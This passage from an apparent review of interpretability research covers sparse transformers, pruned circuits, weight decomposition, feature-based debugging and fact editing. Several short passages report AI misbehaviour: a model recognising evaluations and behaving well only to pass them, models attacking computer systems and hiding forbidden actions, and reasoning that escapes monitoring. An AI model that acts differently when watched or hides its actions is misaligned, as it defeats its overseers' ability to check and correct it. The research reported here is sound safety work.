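This is better evidence than the pruning scores, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. But the explanation leaves out a lot. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, while its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to make up for components they had removed as redundant.

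### Remembering a variable's type

The task closest to recalling a fact concerns a variable called "current". The code first defines it as either an empty set or an empty string. Later it mentions the variable again, and the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Two heads do most of the work:

1. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of the empty set or string.
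2. When the name comes up again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that earlier position and copies the type from there.

The variable and its type are like the subject and object of a fact, but this fact comes from the prompt. The weights contain a procedure for looking up a type and do not record that "current" is a set, so changing the first line of code changes the answer without any edit to the model. None of the 20 tasks requires recalling a fact about the world, such as which city the Space Needle is in, so these experiments do not show where a sparse model would store one.

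The task also shows why Gao and colleagues preferred averages to activation patching. In a version with many variable names, the two prompts in each pair use the same name but give it different types, so patching between them would miss the head that copies the name.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit that pattern. Making a model sparser also worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

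They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. The training favors translations that let a computation start in one model, finish in the other, and still reproduce the dense model's predictions.

In a test with two 4-layer models, one sparse and one dense, researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quote. They changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was weaker. These experiments changed activations but not the dense model's weights, so the edits were not lasting.

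### Are the pruned circuits real?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four further experiments suggested that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use.

The most striking experiment used a nonsense task. The model normally had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and pruning left a circuit of about 10 nodes that did this. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy, so the behaviour was created by the choice of which nodes to delete.

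The other experiments compared pruned circuits with the models they came from:

- In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were close to zero everywhere except at names.
- Some nodes changed their roles. One separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.
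- Pruning sometimes found a shortcut. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with "him", to match the first name. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs gave circuits that were almost always wrong on such sentences.

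The researcher had set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues use averages, so the criticism applies less directly to their circuits. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from random training text. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model.

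The rescaling step before the output can also inflate a pruned circuit's performance. Deleting nodes makes the final residual stream smaller, and rescaling then enlarges what is left, so a weak signal for the right answer can become a strong one. Keeping the original scale made circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so it isn't a complete remedy.

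One of the developers of parameter decomposition, a way to split up a trained network's weights, replied that his group had seen similar problems. He suspected that pruning selects deletions whose effects cancel. Suppose node A adds 3 to a logit and node B subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look irrelevant, although deleting either alone would change it. He recommended deleting random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

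### Explaining one weight at a time

Testing an explanation on all kinds of text also helps avoid fitting it to one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for single MLP weights. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short program, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

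To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then only where it applies. A rule passes if the first test undoes at least 75 percent of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere, and the second undoes no more than 25 percent. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would undo all the damage. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on text not used to write it.

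| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of this work for ICML 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers every figure but makes the advantage of sparse models clearer. The figures can also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

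In one example, a neuron in the sparse code model seems to simply detect numbers. Its nine input weights have more specific roles, such as responding to numbers with one, two or three digits. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. They also depend only on nearby tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as "this name belongs to a person". A weight that helps recall facts about people could therefore easily fail the test.

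### Splitting the weights of an existing network

Parameter decomposition is meant to make an ordinary network readable without retraining it. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices uvᵀ, like the key-value memories in the one-layer networks.

Each part takes the input's component along v and produces an output along u. Many sums give the same matrix, so the method searches for one in which only a few parts are needed for each input. These parts add up to the original weights, unlike a transcoder, which replaces an MLP with a new network.

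Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, using parts that were each as large as the whole network. This took a lot of memory, and researchers had to guess in advance how many parts an input would use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the small parts shown above and trains an auxiliary network to predict which of them each input needs. It tests the parts by removing random amounts of those predicted to be unnecessary.

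Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary to the training. The adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage. If two parts cancel each other out, the adversary can remove just one, so the method has to count both as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this decomposition to a 4-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Keeping only the necessary parts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition withstands only a limited search by the adversary. The output changed moderately after 20 search steps but was unrelated to the original after 320. The researchers don't think complete resistance is desirable,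 because a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that really are inactive, but they would like more resistance than they achieved.

### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of parts that could produce this answer with the rest removed. They found six, which raised the probability to about 90 percent. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

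This six-part explanation is easy to understand, but the probability fell below 0.05 percent when the adversary chose which of the other parts to remove. When Bushnaq and colleagues included the adversary in the search, they needed 150 parts, and the probability still fell to 44 percent under attack. The six parts belong to the mechanism, since removing one of them from the full model changes its answer to "his", but they do not include the parts that suppress other continuations. This agrees with the criticism of pruning in sparse models, and these results measure how much a small circuit can leave out in the same model.

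Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a different decomposition to single matrices in three larger models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their method links each part to a feature of the model's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. To test whether the parts had recognisable meanings, they gave a language model four texts that activate one part and one that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62 percent of the time for a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 20 percent, the same as guessing, for parts found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination, so their parts may be easier to interpret without being more faithful.

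### Editing with decomposed weights

Each part has one write vector, so editing that vector can redirect the part's output. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that becomes active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not after colons in ordinary text. They pointed its write vector towards the letter "o" so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning did less damage than the edit to the surrounding text but more to text elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this task because it looked easy for their method.

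*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) comes closest to editing a fact. Python programmers usually import the library numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd", so a language model trained on code learns to complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with those short names. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the weights that process these two prompts, and put everything else into one large leftover part per matrix. This takes much less computation than decomposing the whole model, so they could use a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small.

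They first checked the method on the 4-layer model. Decomposing the two prompts together gave 77 parts, 69 of which closely matched parts found by decomposing each prompt separately. In the 12-layer model they found 248 parts. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas, and others for both. Removing the parts specific to one library stopped the model from giving that library's short name and had almost no effect on other text.

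They then swapped the two short names, "np" and "pd". They chose one numpy part and one pandas part in block 9's attention, and another such pair in its MLP. Within each pair, they swapped the write vectors and adjusted their lengths, but left the read vectors unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer pieces of code. Its other predictions hardly changed, even in unrelated places where it had predicted "np" or "pd". They tried only these two pairs, so the result did not depend on searching through many possible swaps.

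The model may have learned only a fixed sequence of tokens, although one can describe the edit as changing a fact with numpy as the subject, its usual short name as the relation and "np" as the object. To test whether the model learned the fact, one would also prompt it for the short name in ordinary English, much as a paraphrase score tests an edit made with ROME. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the example a relatively easy target and expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. They also warn that if a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the decomposition may find only some of them, because a few can be enough to reproduce the answer.

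## Debugging a gender shortcut and a wrong comparison of numbers

Swapping the short names of numpy and pandas introduced deliberate mistakes into a model. More often, developers have a model that already makes mistakes and don't know why. If tracing can find the cause, they may be able to remove it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their gender. The same year, the research organisation Transluce traced why a chatbot said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Both repairs worked, but a simpler method might have worked too. Such doubts helped change what some of the largest interpretability teams work on.

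### A classifier with two ways to be right

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses. On these examples, a classifier that detects women gets the same perfect score as one that detects nurses, so the labels don't show that the researchers want it to detect profession rather than gender.

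The linear classifier computed a weighted sum of activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time. If "nurse" counts as a guess of "female" and "professor" as a guess of "male", it got the gender right 87.4 percent of the time. These two figures imply that it classified about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

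### Scoring the features

To find out what the classifier relied on, Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries. They kept what the features missed as an error term, which accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Adding this term back gives the original vector exactly, so they could treat the features as parts of the model.

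The obvious way to score a feature is to set it to zero and see how much the classifier's loss rises. With so many features, this would take too many runs, so the researchers turned to a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the gradient of the loss:

estimated effect = gradient × (0 − activation)

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.2. Removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the feature helps the classifier. This estimate is too low if the gradient gets steeper as the activation falls to zero. If the gradient averages −0.4 over that range, the true effect is 1.2. Marks and colleagues found that the quick estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used gradients at ten points between the activation and zero, much as Dai and colleagues had done for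 neurons in BERT.

They added up each feature's effects over all the words of a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept those with the largest effects, which left 67 features.

Before applying the method to the classifier, the researchers tested it on grammar, such as whether Pythia-70M continues "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" or "do". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. This comparison favours features, because one error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream badly hurt performance. A circuit small enough to label by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

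Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including entries of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues studied the hidden units of MLPs, so their finding that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of features does not contradict this one.

### Deciding which features to remove

The researchers then labelled the 67 features by hand, using general text instead of the biographies, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women when the biography was about a woman.

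They set the 55 features to zero on every input and left the other 12 alone. They call this method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. An optional last step is to train the classifier further on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still set to zero, which can restore some of the accuracy lost by removing them.

The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. A classifier that always got the profession right would score 50 on gender. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

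| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

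SHIFT with further training did as well on average as a classifier trained on balanced data, and came within three points of it on the worst group, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The concept bottleneck is a classifier whose only input is how closely the model's activations match a list of chosen concepts. It also needs no balanced labels, but it did clearly worse.

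For the two rows above the last one, the researchers used balanced labels instead of human judgement to choose the 55 components that contributed most to guessing gender, then removed them. With features, this gave the same accuracy on professions as SHIFT, so human judgement was as good a guide as the labels. But the worst-group figure in that row, 62.9, looks wrong. If the four groups are the same size, the row's other two numbers imply that no group scored below about 68 percent.

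Removing 55 neurons helped much less than removing 55 features. Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Comparing equal numbers of neurons and features is somewhat unfair, since their grammar tests suggest that a behaviour spreads over many more neurons than features.

### How far the result goes

SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. But in this experiment, the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and knew it was gender. Someone without that knowledge might have kept more of the 55 features or removed some of the 12 useful features. In a better test, people who don't know how the training data was selected would judge the features.

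Anyone who suspects a gender shortcut can also easily delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training, though the table does not include this method. If labelled biographies of male nurses are available, training on them gives 93.0 percent without any autoencoders. SHIFT is therefore most useful when such examples are missing.

Marks and colleagues describe situations where a shortcut would match the intended label in every training example. In medical data, all the examples of one class might come from a different source than the rest. They also worry about future models that do work people cannot easily check. During training, a good answer and one that merely looks good to the grader would earn the same reward, and nobody could supply labelled examples that distinguish them.

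The method also depends on the autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train but need training only once per model. If the classifier had relied on gender through an error term, a person reading the features would not have seen it.

### Why 9.11 looked larger than 9.8

Transluce worked with neurons instead of features. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They fine-tuned another language model to write the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce then built an interface that groups the neurons most active on a prompt by their descriptions and lets the user silence them.

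In its best-known example, the model was asked which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11, and answered 9.11. The interface pointed to neurons for Bible verses and for the September 11 attacks, and silencing neurons of this kind led the model to the right answer. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so a model that partly treats the numbers as verses or dates might call 9.11 larger.

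The corrected answer is evidence that these neurons influenced the model on this question, but it doesn't show that the model now compares decimals properly, since anything that pushed the answer towards 9.8 would have looked like a success. Researchers could test this with pairs where the order of verses gives the right answer, such as 9.2 and 9.8, and with pairs listed in the opposite order. They would also need to silence the same number of other active neurons as a control, because Wang and Veitch found that randomly chosen attention heads could often control truthfulness as well as the selected ones did. A permanent edit would have to preserve the model's knowledge of the order of real verses and dates.

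A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's launch announcement, describes a similar repair. Llama had said there are no r's in "berry". The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed these neurons, the model correctly counted two. Tracing suggested a possible cause that few people would have guessed. But the comment covers a single question and mentions no tests of other words or control neurons.

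Someone who only wants the right answer might do better to change the prompt, for example by writing 9.80 instead of 9.8. That takes seconds and leaves the model unchanged, but it would not explain the mistake or reveal other questions that cause it.

### When probes do better

The simplest way to read information from a model is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on its activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could improve on probes at detecting harmful intent in user prompts, mainly on prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

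The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few interpretable features should pick up fewer accidental clues and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar disappointment. Autoencoders at first looked promising for spotting poor-quality datasets and for finding spurious correlations, the use Marks and colleagues had demonstrated, but simple methods achieved similar results.

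*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* counts SHIFT among several encouraging results that each examine a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, says that the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to beat the baselines, were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they found a strong enough baseline.

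These findings weaken the general case for autoencoders but do not overturn the SHIFT result. The original gender classifier was a linear probe, and it failed because its labels could not separate gender from profession. A person supplied the missing information by reading the features. If good labels exist, a probe can learn from them directly, so the features add little.

So tracing seems most worthwhile when a model does something wrong and nobody knows why, or when nobody can collect the examples that would correct it. Even then, quicker checks are worth trying first. In the gender case, looking at the model's mistakes on a few biographies of male nurses would have revealed the problem within minutes. Marks and colleagues also ran their method without choosing a question in advance. They sorted text into clusters of similar predictions and traced a circuit for each. This produced thousands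 of circuits, some of which showed that one cluster combined several mechanisms, but they say evaluating these circuits remains an open problem.

### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent half a year on the athlete lookup, announced a broader change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems whose solution would help the development of artificial general intelligence go well, and where its skills give it an advantage.

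They give two kinds of reasons. First, AI has progressed quickly, which has created new problems and opportunities. Second, the field's useful results so far have all come from very incomplete understanding, while a nearly complete explanation of a model still seems far out of reach. They don't claim that such an explanation is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. They consider the new approach's own promise the strongest argument for it.

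Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in activation space that represented this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, a technique called steering. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers didn't need to trace how the model recognised a test to get this result.

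The DeepMind team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests where success would indicate progress on the real problem. It regrets not having done this for autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features, but it didn't know how accurate they needed to be to be useful. It learned much more from trying to use them, including for unlearning, where the results were also poor.

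For new projects, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only if these fail. By this rule, researchers would first try deleting gendered words, and would train an autoencoder for SHIFT only if that failed. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

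### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

Anthropic's team, which had traced the Dallas prompt, announced a similar move a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's earlier goal as fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research, including attempts to describe a model's thinking at levels other than single components.

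Lindsey first notes that developers monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning. The team expects this to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations might catch what no longer appears in the text.

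Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. Their task is similar to the debugging that Marks and colleagues did, except that nobody planted the cause and the models are far larger. Investigators may not know in advance which property matters, so they may need more than a probe, which detects a property someone has thought to look for.

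The two teams have reached similar priorities but emphasize different reasons. DeepMind's argument relies heavily on its disappointment with a method. Lindsey starts from the need for answers now, which would be a reason to change direction even if work toward full explanation were going well.

### Those who still want a full explanation

Some researchers think the turn away from full explanation is premature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, whose author also worked on the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, argues that the field is making steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Its first reason for continuing is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. For example, Gao and colleagues used the bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes on long lists, which they then found in the complete model.

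*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach evaluates methods. Looking inside a model takes extra work, yet methods that do so are compared on the same tasks with methods that don't. Over time, researchers will keep whatever performs best on the task, whether or not it taught them anything about the model. This danger seems real, but the DeepMind team's experience with autoencoders shows the opposite danger too, since scores improved for a year but were little evidence of understanding or usefulness.

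One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained beforehand how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer them. A third, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thought its disappointments were foreseeable.

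Some evidence also suggests that understanding how models work has unplanned benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* mentions that the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. Nobody would have predicted that by testing whether induction heads help with some existing task.

In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company Goodfire says it believes developers can build the most advanced models so that people understand them, before superintelligent models are in wide use. Its later work on neurons encouraged many who share this hope. But mostly accurate labels for each neuron do not yet explain why a model attacked a computer system, and the nearly complete explanations from sparse transformers so far concern quotation marks and brackets in Python.

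## Questions that depend on an edited fact

Correcting a fact in a model is more useful if the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact also change. Suppose a researcher changes a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then give Italy as the tower's country, Italian as the local language, and the Colosseum rather than the Louvre as a nearby landmark. Its answers about the tower's height and designer should stay the same, and it should still name Paris as the capital of France. Some questions have no clear answer, such as whether Paris still commissioned the tower for the World's Fair of 1889. Tests of editing mostly cover consequences that follow from the new fact by a simple rule.

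### Two tests of consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which would apply to the Eiffel Tower roughly as follows:

- Logical generalization: a list of landmarks in Rome should now include the tower.
- Compositionality I: the model should combine the new city with what it knows about that city, and answer "Italy" when asked for the tower's country.
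- Compositionality II: the edit should also work when the question describes the tower without naming it, for example as Gustave Eiffel's most famous landmark.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should hold for other names, such as "La Tour Eiffel".
- Preservation: if a relation has several right answers, adding one should not remove the others.
- Relation specificity: the tower's height and designer should stay the same.

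Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editing methods often failed to make these changes consistently. In-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, did best on their benchmark. The benchmark tests one edit at a time and covers chains of at most two facts.

Scores on RippleEdits are also hard to compare, because they include only edits that passed an initial check. When Park and Jo ran 100 edits on their diffusion models and two ordinary ones, between 18 and 99 passed, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on the easiest edits could therefore score higher than one that succeeds on nearly all 100.

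*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. One question asks who is head of state of the country where the football coach Fernando Santos is a citizen. The model has to get from Santos to Portugal, and from Portugal to its president. If an edit changes Santos's citizenship, the final answer should change too, even though the edit never mentioned a president.

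According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), the main part of MQuAKE has 1,000 two-step cases, 1,000 three-step cases and 1,000 four-step cases, each with three wordings of its question. Another part has 1,868 cases that Zhong and colleagues based on real changes in the world, and three quarters of these have two steps.

On the real changes, every method tested on GPT-J except fine-tuning edited the single facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell far below the unedited model's. Accuracy recovered substantially when the edited model wrote out its intermediate steps. The model could evidently recall the new fact but had trouble using it without first writing it down.

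### Why the later step can fail

The order of the layers may explain why an edited model fails on such questions. For example, a rank-one edit might change an MLP in the middle of the network so that it adds Rome to the residual stream at the word "Tower". When the prompt is "The country of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", attention heads in higher layers copy Rome to the end of the prompt, where the model still has to get from Rome to Italy. If the MLPs that could do this are mostly in lower layers, they have already run by the time Rome arrives. A one-layer network has no later MLP for this step.

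Writing down "Rome" avoids the problem because the word then enters the network as a new token and passes through every layer.

The edited fact can also be the later step. Suppose a researcher edits an MLP at the token "Italy" so that the model gives Milan as the country's capital. A question about the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands doesn't contain that token. The model may work out "Italy" only after the edited layer, and look up its capital in a higher MLP that still gives Rome. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, IFMET, that edits both shallow and deep layers for this reason.

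*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J on questions that combine two facts, with the edited fact first in 240 questions and second in 359. It also tests each fact on its own, which helps distinguish a failed edit from damage to the other fact or a failure to combine the two. When the edited fact comes second, its new object is the correct final answer, so a model that gives the new object too readily will score well.

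### An edited answer that takes over

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how edits affect the circuits that recall facts. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and a newer small model, TinyLlama. To find a circuit, they set the connections between components to zero one at a time, and permanently removed each connection if zeroing it hardly lowered the log-probability of the right answer.

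In GPT-2 medium, the remaining circuits contained less than a tenth of the connections. On the facts used to find them, they ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the whole model. Results on new facts varied widely. The circuit for the countries of landmarks scored 36 percent, compared with 16 percent for the whole model, but the circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored 13 percent, compared with 93 percent for the whole model.

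Yao and colleagues then compared circuits before and after an edit. In one example, they edited the model to answer "Intel" to a prompt about a controller. Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" to the end of the prompt. After a rank-one edit, the edited MLP added "Intel" at the subject, and the same head, which had not been edited, copied "Intel" instead.

Fine-tuning the MLP in layer 0 worked more crudely. That MLP alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10, so "Intel" was the top answer from the start. Both edited models also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

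To test multi-step questions, Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the currency and capital of his home country. The unedited model had answered both questions correctly, but the edited one answered "China" to both. A head that had previously extracted the final answer now extracted "China". In this case the new fact reached the end of the prompt, but the model gave it as the answer instead of using it to look up the currency or capital.

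The unedited model in the same experiment may not have been combining facts at all, because it still gave the right currency or capital when the researchers removed the words about the home country. It may have gone directly from Mugler to the answer, much like the suspected shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Changing his country would not remove such a shortcut. The evidence on multi-step questions comes from a few worked cases, so it shows how an edit can fail but not how often it fails this way.

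Unedited models can make a similar mistake. When one was asked for Malaysia's currency, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" were available by the middle layers, but an attention head selected "Malaysian".

### Editing the circuit for a whole chain

If an edit fails because other components don't use the new fact properly, one remedy is to change those components too. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method called MCircKE:

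1. Join the facts of a case into one multi-step prompt, such as the question about Fernando Santos. Write a corrupted version with another subject, such as Lionel Messi.
2. Score each connection between components by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by an average gradient. The gradients come from five points between the prompts, much as Marks and colleagues scored features in the profession classifier.
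3. Keep the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative. The researchers kept 4,000 in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL.
4. Train the model on the edited fact, changing only the weight matrices in this circuit.

The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix W fixed and learns a small addition:

W_new = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is 32, so the product BA is a sum of at most 32 rank-one matrices. A ROME edit adds one rank-one matrix to a single MLP.

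The table gives percent accuracy on the single edited facts, then on the multi-step questions in MQuAKE. CaKE is an earlier method that generates practice questions using the new fact and trains the model on them.

| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 53.0 / 15.0 | 71.7 / 35.0 | 64.9 / 50.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 61.5 / 12.5 | 76.7 / 40.5 | 73.9 / 49.0 |
| GPT-J | 52.5 / 23.2 | 85.3 / 56.3 | 85.2 / 59.3 |
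| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 / 39.0 | 84.5 / 35.4 | 87.9 / 46.2 |

Forgotten edits don't fully explain ROME's low scores. If GPT-2 XL succeeded at each of two independent steps 61.5 percent of the time, it would answer about 38 percent of two-step questions correctly. It answered 17.8 percent correctly. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the unedited models answer the original questions, and a model as small as GPT-2 XL may be poor at combining facts even without an edit.

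MCircKE did best on multi-step questions in every model, although its lead over CaKE shrank from 15 points in GPT-2 Large to 3 in GPT-J. It also had an advantage over ROME, because its prompt in step 1 follows the same chain of facts that the benchmark then tests. MCircKE doesn't train on the final answer, but the prompt does show which consequence of the edit will be tested. Someone who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would want its answers about the country, the language and the nearby landmarks to change, and a circuit for one of these questions might not work for the others.

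Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of circuit matters by training other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases, which were evidently easier than average. The model answered 67.7 percent of the multi-step questions correctly after editing with MCircKE, 39.3 percent after training the whole network, and 26.0 percent after training only the MLPs. This supports the idea that attention has to change too.

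A control with randomly chosen connections scored only 15.1 percent. GPT-2 Large has 756 heads and MLPs, so 4,000 random connections would involve nearly all of them. It is unclear why training these components should work so much worse than training everything.

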